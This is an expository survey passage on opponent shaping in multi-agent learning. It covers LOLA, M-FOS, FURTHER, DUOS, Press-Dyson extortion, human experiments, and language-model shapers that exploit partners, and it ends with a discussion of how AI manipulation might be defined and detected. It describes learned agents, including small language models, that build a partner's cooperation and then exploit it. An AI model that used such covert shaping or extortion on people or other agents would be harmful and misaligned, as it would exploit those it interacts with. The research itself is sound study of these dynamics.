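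Lu and colleagues suspect that M-FOS beats LOLA because it looks further ahead. But M-MAML looks just as far ahead, and against a naive learner it did hardly better than LOLA. Much of M-FOS's advantage may come from its freedom to choose any policy after each update, which lets it make use of looking ahead.

M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, so the warning by Foerster and colleagues was justified. However, Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two algorithms and reported the better result for each matchup. M-FOS exploited LOLA only when trained with a genetic algorithm, which tries many random variations and keeps the best. With the other algorithm, M-FOS scored −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, close to mutual cooperation.

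Two M-FOS agents can learn together without the regress, because neither differentiates through the other's learning. But such training is unstable and depends heavily on where it starts. Lu and colleagues therefore first trained each agent only with naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. The agents learned to play something close to tit for tat with each other.

The planner could read its partner's policy directly in the prisoner's dilemma but saw only records of play in the Coin Game, where two M-FOS agents scored 20.6 each, compared with 4.3 for two ordinary learners. It still had an advantage over a player with a single partner because, according to *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), the original M-FOS averaged over a batch of games at each update to get all the information it needed for shaping.

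### FURTHER: where the partner's learning ends up

FURTHER, the method of Kim and colleagues, maximises the long-run average reward per round, ρ, given how the partner's policy will change in response to the planner's. Its Bellman equation has no discount factor:

v(s, θ₂) = expected value of [ r − ρ + v(s′, θ₂′) ]

Here r is the reward this round, and s′ and θ₂′ are the next state and the partner's updated parameters. The value v measures how far the planner's total reward from this position will be above or below what it would earn at the long-run average rate, ρ. A temporary loss lowers v but leaves ρ unchanged, so any lasting improvement justifies any temporary loss. In practice, the training also favours reaching the same end with smaller temporary losses.

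One experiment used a game in which two players want to choose the same action but disagree about which. The planner preferred B, and its partner, a simple learner, began with a preference for S. The FURTHER planner kept choosing B and received no reward until the partner's estimate of S had fallen below its estimate of B. After that, the planner received a reward of 2 per round. LILI, which uses discounted rewards, often settled on S.

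Suppose that giving in is worth 1 a round. For a planner with discount factor δ, holding out for n rounds is then at least as good as giving in if 2δⁿ is at least 1. With δ = 0.9, the planner should wait no more than six rounds, and with δ = 0.99, no more than 68. A planner that maximizes average reward will wait any finite number of rounds.

In theory, a high enough discount factor would therefore have solved LILI's problem for any given partner. Kim and colleagues tried several values, but LILI fell short with all of them, and its training became unstable as δ approached 1. The difficulty of learning with a high discount factor may thus have contributed as much to LILI's failure as discounting itself.

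FURTHER does not need access to its partner's parameters. Like LILI, it uses an encoder to infer a latent strategy from experience, but it trains its decoder to predict the partner's actions. In a game where both players had the same payoffs, pairs of FURTHER agents were more successful than pairs of LILI agents at reaching the better of two equilibria. The other main tests were contests, such as matching pennies and simulated sumo wrestling, and none was a prisoner's dilemma. The tests show that FURTHER can influence how a partner learns, but they provide little evidence about whether it can get a partner to cooperate when that partner is tempted to defect.

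The theory also assumes that learning includes some random variation, which fades over time, and that every policy can eventually lead to every other. The long-run average then does not depend on where the agents began, and no mistake has permanent effects. The second assumption fails with a partner like GRIM, which defects forever once the other agent defects.

### Short and long foresight compared

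Suppose the partner's behaviour changes only after its fifth update. Until then, the planner loses 1 per update by investing, and afterwards it gains g per update.

| Method | What the planner counts | When it invests |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Its return after the partner's next update | Never, because the next update changes nothing |
| M-FOS | 100 updates, discounted by 0.99 each | If g is at least 0.084 |
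| FURTHER | The average over an unlimited future | If g is above zero |

None of these is right for every relationship. If the two agents will stop interacting after seven updates, investing lowers the planner's total payoff even when g is 2, but a planner that maximises the long-run average will still invest. M-FOS can account for a known ending if it trains on histories of the right length.

A planner with an explicit belief would also estimate how likely the partner is to change at all. If g is 2 and the planner gives up after five updates without success, investing over the 100 updates is worthwhile when the probability of change is above about 0.042. Huang and colleagues' mediator, discussed earlier, makes this kind of calculation over a list of possible learning rules and can pay to find out which one is correct.

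LOLA does not represent uncertainty about its partner. It assumes one learning rule and, when it infers the partner's parameters, uses a single best estimate. M-FOS does not need to test a partner whose policy it can observe. When it cannot observe the policy, it may learn to test the partner if testing raised its total reward in training, but it has no explicit probabilities to indicate when a new partner is unlike those it trained with. FURTHER's encoder does produce a probability distribution over strategies, but its policy acts on one inferred strategy at a time, so the planner does not calculate the value of a test.

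Later researchers have removed some of these limits. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* presents a simpler version of M-FOS whose agent acts on its own history of play. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a learning rule that needs only the agent's own experience and payoffs once in use. Such agents no longer need access to their partner's internal workings or knowledge of how it learns, but they still have to train with other learners first.

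## Extortion, mutual cooperation and who gains from shaping

A planner can make its partner more cooperative without making the partner better off. Naive learners paired with M-FOS, for example, ended up worse off than under mutual defection. Whether the partner gains depends on whether the planner reciprocates or exploits the partner's cooperation, and on whether the partner can also shape the planner.

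### A fixed strategy that takes the larger share

In *extortion*, the planner makes cooperation the partner's best reply but keeps most of the gains. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can enforce such a division with a fixed rule that depends only on the previous round. The table describes one of their strategies for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player's *gain* is its payoff minus the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

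| Last round | Planner's chance of cooperating next | Change from its last move | Planner's gain minus three times the partner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −2/13 | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 |
| Only the planner cooperated | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column shows how the planner's cooperation changes from one round to the next, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Each entry is 1/26 of the number to its right. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the planner's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever. The last column must therefore average zero too, so the planner's average gain is three times the partner's, whatever the partner does.

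| How often the partner cooperates | Planner's average payoff | Partner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

A partner that cares only about its own payoff does best against an extortionate planner by cooperating in every round. Press and Dyson simulated a partner that changed its strategy in small steps to raise its own score, against a planner that demanded five times the partner's gain. In every run the partner ended up cooperating fully, earning 1.59 a round while the planner earned 3.94. If the planner keeps raising its demand, the partner's payoff for full cooperation falls towards 1 and the partner loses its reason to cooperate.

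In the example with a factor of three, the partner is better off than under mutual defection but worse off than under mutual cooperation. It can earn more than 1.91 a round only if the planner changes its strategy. Refusing to cooperate lowers the partner's payoff by 0.91 a round and the planner's by 2.73, which may persuade the planner to offer better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or reject the offer. A naive learner never refuses for this reason, because it treats the planner's strategy as fixed.

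### How people respond to extortion

People do resist extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them what kind of opponent they faced. Some programs used extortion, and others used generous strategies, which also reward cooperation but never end up ahead of the other player. Against every program, a student would have maximised expected earnings by always cooperating.

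The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but students cooperated with them in only 34.2 per cent of rounds, compared with 67.7 per cent with the generous programs. As a result, the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones. A third of the students playing extortionate programs never cooperated in the last ten rounds, compared with only one of the 30 playing generous programs. With the most extortionate program, a student who cooperated 10 per cent less lost about 1.1 cents a round and lowered the program's earnings by 2.9 cents.

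Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as punishment for unfairness. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports the opposite result and suggests that the students had too little opportunity to learn which choices raised their payoffs. Hilbe and colleagues had considered this explanation and pointed out that the generous programs were just as complex and offered similar incentives. But the generous programs cooperated in the first round and sometimes after mutual defection. The extortionate programs did neither, so students facing them had to cooperate first and had fewer chances to discover that cooperation raised their payoffs.

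Extortion seems to work better when the planner has more power than its partner. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, powerful players who extorted earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who did not. Their partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. The players chose whether to extort, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that people try to extort each other, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

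### From extortion to cooperation

Extortion may also be a stage on the way to fairer cooperation. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, argue for this in three steps:

1. A planner that observes how a naive learner changes will learn to extort it.
2. If two such planners train with each other, each one's extortion gives the other a reason to cooperate more, and both end up cooperating.
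3. Planners therefore need to train with both naive learners and other planners. The naive learners give them a reason to abandon mutual defection, and the other planners give them a reason to abandon extortion.

The evidence that planners extort naive learners is strong. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Meulemans and colleagues found that even a planner that began by always defecting learned to extort them. Lee and colleagues later rebuilt the method, which has no public code, and reproduced its success against naive learners.

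Under the payoffs above, two extortioners each have a reason to change. If both use the strategy with a factor of three, each one's gain must be three times the other's, so both gains must be zero and each player earns 1 a round. Either could earn 1.91 by cooperating fully while the other kept extorting. When Meulemans and colleagues trained two extortioners together, both became cooperative.

This outcome depends on both players continuing to learn. If only one gives way, it earns 1.91 and the other earns 3.73. According to Hilbe and colleagues, earlier theoretical work had found that extortioners do well if they refuse to change or change more slowly than their partners. Lee and colleagues ran a tournament that included two players that could no longer change, M-FOS and a simpler version of it called SHAPER. Both had trained against naive learners. M-FOS earned 3.88 a round with a naive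 learner and SHAPER earned 3.53, but they earned only 1.42 and 1.35 with each other.

Meulemans and colleagues also use their argument to explain why LOLA agents cooperate. A LOLA agent simulates its partner as a naive learner, starting from the partner's current policy. If it simulates only a few steps, the simulated partner still behaves much like the real one, which is trying to shape the agent, so the agent has reasons to avoid both defection and extortion. If it simulates many steps, the simulated partner becomes an ordinary naive learner, and extortion looks best.

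As this explanation predicts, pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead and earned little when they looked many steps ahead. To find out why they earned little, the researchers took a policy trained with 20 steps and paired it with a new naive learner, which it extorted into unfair cooperation. The LOLA agents had therefore earned little because each was trying to extort the other, not because they had learned to defect unconditionally.

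The claim that training needs a mixed population is less secure. In experiments by Meulemans and colleagues, mixed groups learned to cooperate, while groups of only planners stayed in mutual defection. They then repeated the test with neural networks that remembered many games and had to infer what kind of partner they faced. These agents cooperated with each other and extorted naive learners. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce the mixed-group result, but their reconstruction fell far short of the target they had set. The reconstruction may be faulty, since they had no original code to check it against.

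Agents can also learn to cooperate without any naive learners in the group. Lee and colleagues trained one version of their method only against copies of itself, and the copies were cooperating fully after about ten matches. During training, however, each copy received credit for the average of both players' payoffs, so the copies had a common interest that self-interested planners lack.

Shaping can benefit a naive learner if it makes the pair more productive. Meulemans and colleagues tested a two-player version of Cleanup, the game in which apples grow faster when somebody cleans the river. Players could also "zap" each other, which temporarily stopped the victim from moving. Their planner led naive learners to zap less and to clean more than the planner did. Even so, the learners earned more than they did with planners trained by other methods, because lower pollution left more apples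 to collect.

### Why having to infer the partner helps

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, showed that agents can learn to cooperate without a separate class of naive learners. Their agents are *sequence models*, neural networks that choose each move based on the whole game so far. Each agent played half its training games against another learning agent and half against a player with a random fixed strategy, without being told which kind of partner it had. The agents learned to cooperate with each other in 100-round prisoner's dilemmas under both training algorithms the researchers tried.

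The agents defected instead if they trained only with another learning agent, or if they still met varied partners but received a description of each one at the start of the game.

Knowing more about a partner can prevent cooperation. An agent that has to infer its partner's strategy must adapt during the game, for example by exploiting a partner that always cooperates but cooperating with one that plays tit for tat. A partner can influence such an agent by behaving in a way that makes cooperation look like the best reply. If the agent knows from the start that its partner is another learner, it can keep a separate policy for such partners and need not adapt during the game. The partner then gains nothing by trying to influence it, and both settle on defection.

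Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in stages. They first trained an agent only against random fixed strategies, and it learned to identify its partner and adapt within a single game. They then froze that agent and trained a second one against it, which learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two extortioners together. Each made the other more cooperative during the game, and further training reinforced the change until both cooperated.

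The comparison in which agents knew their partners supports the explanation better than the one without varied partners. In the comparison without varied partners, the researchers also skipped one algorithm's usual preliminary training on games between fixed strategies, so they changed two things at once. All the experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, so they don't show whether the same training produces cooperation in richer settings.

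If the explanation is right, being open to influence exposes an agent to extortion but can also help it reach mutual cooperation. An agent that never adapts to its partner cannot be extorted, but two such agents may remain in mutual defection and earn 1 each. Two agents that can influence each other may earn 3 each. The risk of extortion is greatest for an agent whose partner can influence it but does not adapt in return.

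### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model can shape another. The experiments used two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, which gave their move each round as a single word or letter. One copy was a naive learner that updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after every five episodes, so it learned from how its behaviour affected its partner's learning.

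The payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma were 4, 3, 1 and 0. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

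In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper did better than any of Press and Dyson's extortion strategies, which could earn at most 3.67 with these payoffs. The shaper reduced its cooperation early in training, held it steady for a time to keep the partner cooperating, then slowly withdrew almost all of it. It had to encourage partners that were less cooperative at the start for longer before it could exploit them.

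The researchers measured these payoffs after both models had stopped learning, so the results do not show how long the partner would have kept cooperating. One possible reason it tolerated such bad treatment is that a learner that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting, and so has little chance to discover that defecting would raise its payoff.

In the stag hunt, the same method helped both players. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on the worse equilibrium, in which both hunt hare. With a shaper, every pair learned to hunt stag. The shaper had no reason to exploit its partner, because its highest payoff came from mutual cooperation.

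Garcia Segura and colleagues created a similar incentive in the prisoner's dilemma by raising the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. Both models then learned to cooperate. The partner's payoff rose from 1 to 2.86, although its own incentives had not changed.

They also tried rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but the shaper then cooperated while its partner defected. With that reward, the shaper does better by cooperating whatever its partner does, so it has no reason to retaliate. With the bonus for mutual cooperation, a shaper whose partner defects still does better by defecting too. A planner that cares about its partner may therefore need to make its generosity conditional if it wants cooperation in return.

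These results come from one small model with two possible moves. Larger models that can negotiate or make promises might be harder to shape, or better at shaping others.

### When the influence lies in the order of acts

An extortion strategy of the kind Press and Dyson describe stays the same throughout the game, and the other player's incentive to cooperate is part of the strategy. Lee and colleagues trained a learning rule, DUOS, to earn as much as possible over a whole series of matches. DUOS, by contrast, influences its partner by using its own experience to adjust its policy after each 20-round match.

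In one test, DUOS played 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner. At first, both players cooperated in about half the rounds. By the last match, the learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent.

Lee and colleagues then replayed the series. The learner started from the same policy as before, but DUOS played every match with the policy it had reached by the end of the original series.

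| | DUOS adjusts its policy | DUOS uses its final policy throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's cooperation in the last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's payoff per round in the last match | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| DUOS's payoff per round over all matches | 3.96 | 1.42 |
| Learner's payoff per round over all matches | 0.90 | 1.15 |

DUOS's final policy exploited cooperation that its earlier policies had already produced. The final policy alone therefore explains little about why the learner was cooperating. To detect this kind of influence, an observer has to follow how both players change over time.

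Changing policies also let DUOS earn more than a fixed strategy could from a partner that has finished learning. Such a partner can always get at least 1 a round by defecting, and if it gets 1, the planner can average at most 4.33 with these payoffs. DUOS earned 4.39 in the last match because the learner had not caught up with its latest changes. The two players' rates of cooperation imply that the learner was then earning only about 0.56.

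A fixed extortion strategy can also make a learner cooperate, so the experiment does not show that influence always depends on the order of acts. DUOS does not exploit every partner. Two copies of it cooperated in 99.8 per cent of rounds by the end, although here too the training had rewarded copies for their average payoff when they played each other.

### Influence and manipulation

DUOS and the language model that led its partner to hunt stag both count as influential by Sagheb and colleagues' definition, although DUOS left its partner worse off and the language model helped its partner. The definition also does not require that the partner would agree to the influence.

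*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four properties that might distinguish manipulation from acceptable influence: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It describes difficulties with each and does not settle on a definition.

A system has an incentive to change people's behaviour if doing so would raise its reward in training. This is too broad to identify manipulation, because any planner that invests in a partner's trust has such an incentive, even if it never betrays that trust. A system may also fail to act on an incentive. But the concept is useful for preventing manipulation. Designers can train a system with a model of the world in which its actions don't affect certain features of a person, such as their beliefs or moods. For a planner, this means removing its influence from the latent dynamics. That would remove its reason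 to exploit people by changing their dispositions, but also its reason to accept a loss to earn their trust.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition excludes accidental influence, but it is hard to test when researchers cannot see the system's goals or world model. One sign of intent is that the system adapts its behaviour to preserve its influence when circumstances change.

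*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that courts or regulators could instead infer intent from the aims of the designers, the product or the user, or from foreseeable effects. Lee and colleagues, for example, trained DUOS to maximise its own return, partly against naive learners. They did not instruct it to exploit anyone, but earlier work had shown that such training can produce exploitation. Judging a system by its foreseeable effects avoids having to determine what it intends, but this standard is closer to negligence than to intent.

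**Covertness.** Many accounts treat manipulation as hidden influence, because people cannot consent to influence they do not know about and may fail to resist it. Hilbe and colleagues observe that extortion in a repeated game can be hard to notice because no single move reveals it. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that some manipulation is open, as when someone uses a guilt trip without hiding what they want. Covertness is also hard to measure, since asking people whether a system influenced them can prompt them to say yes.

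Disclosure might be a remedy if secrecy is the problem. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests an interface that warns users about manipulative tactics in a chatbot's replies, and measures how far the users' beliefs shift. Honest arguments change beliefs too, so the size of the shift alone cannot show whether the influence was manipulative.

Disclosing the planner's strategy would protect some partners better than others. A naive learner that understood what DUOS was going to do could stop cooperating before the exploitation began. But a partner that knew it faced a fixed extortion strategy would still earn 1.91 by cooperating and 1 by refusing, so the knowledge would help only if the partner could make the planner change its strategy.

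Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Whether an action counts as harm therefore depends on what would have happened instead.

| Partner's situation | Partner's payoff | Compared with mutual defection (1) | Compared with mutual cooperation (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocates with a planner that keeps cooperating | 3 | Better | The same |
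| Cooperates fully under extortion with a factor of three | 1.91 | Better | Worse |
| Learns naively while playing DUOS | 0.90 | Worse | Worse |

A planner that extorts its partner can argue that the partner is better off than if they had both kept defecting. The partner can reply that the planner could have cooperated fairly. Using mutual defection as the baseline favours the planner, especially if the planner would otherwise have caused the defection.

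A further difficulty with people is that their beliefs and preferences change even when nobody tries to influence them. Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to estimate how a person would have changed without the system, and to count only the difference as the system's effect. That effect may still be good for the person, as when a news service keeps them better informed. Influence can also bypass someone's judgement without making them worse off. For example, changing the default on an organ donation form greatly changes how many people register, partly because choosing differently takes effort.

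Asking whether the partner would agree to the influence does not remove these difficulties. A partner might accept extortion it considers unfair because the alternative is mutual defection. If the influence changes what the partner wants, the partner may approve afterwards of something it would have refused beforehand. The petrol station owner's rival would probably welcome her attempt to end the price war, and he might not mind if she told him exactly what she was doing. Both owners would gain, but motorists would pay more, and neither the definition of influence nor a test of the partner's consent takes motorists into account.
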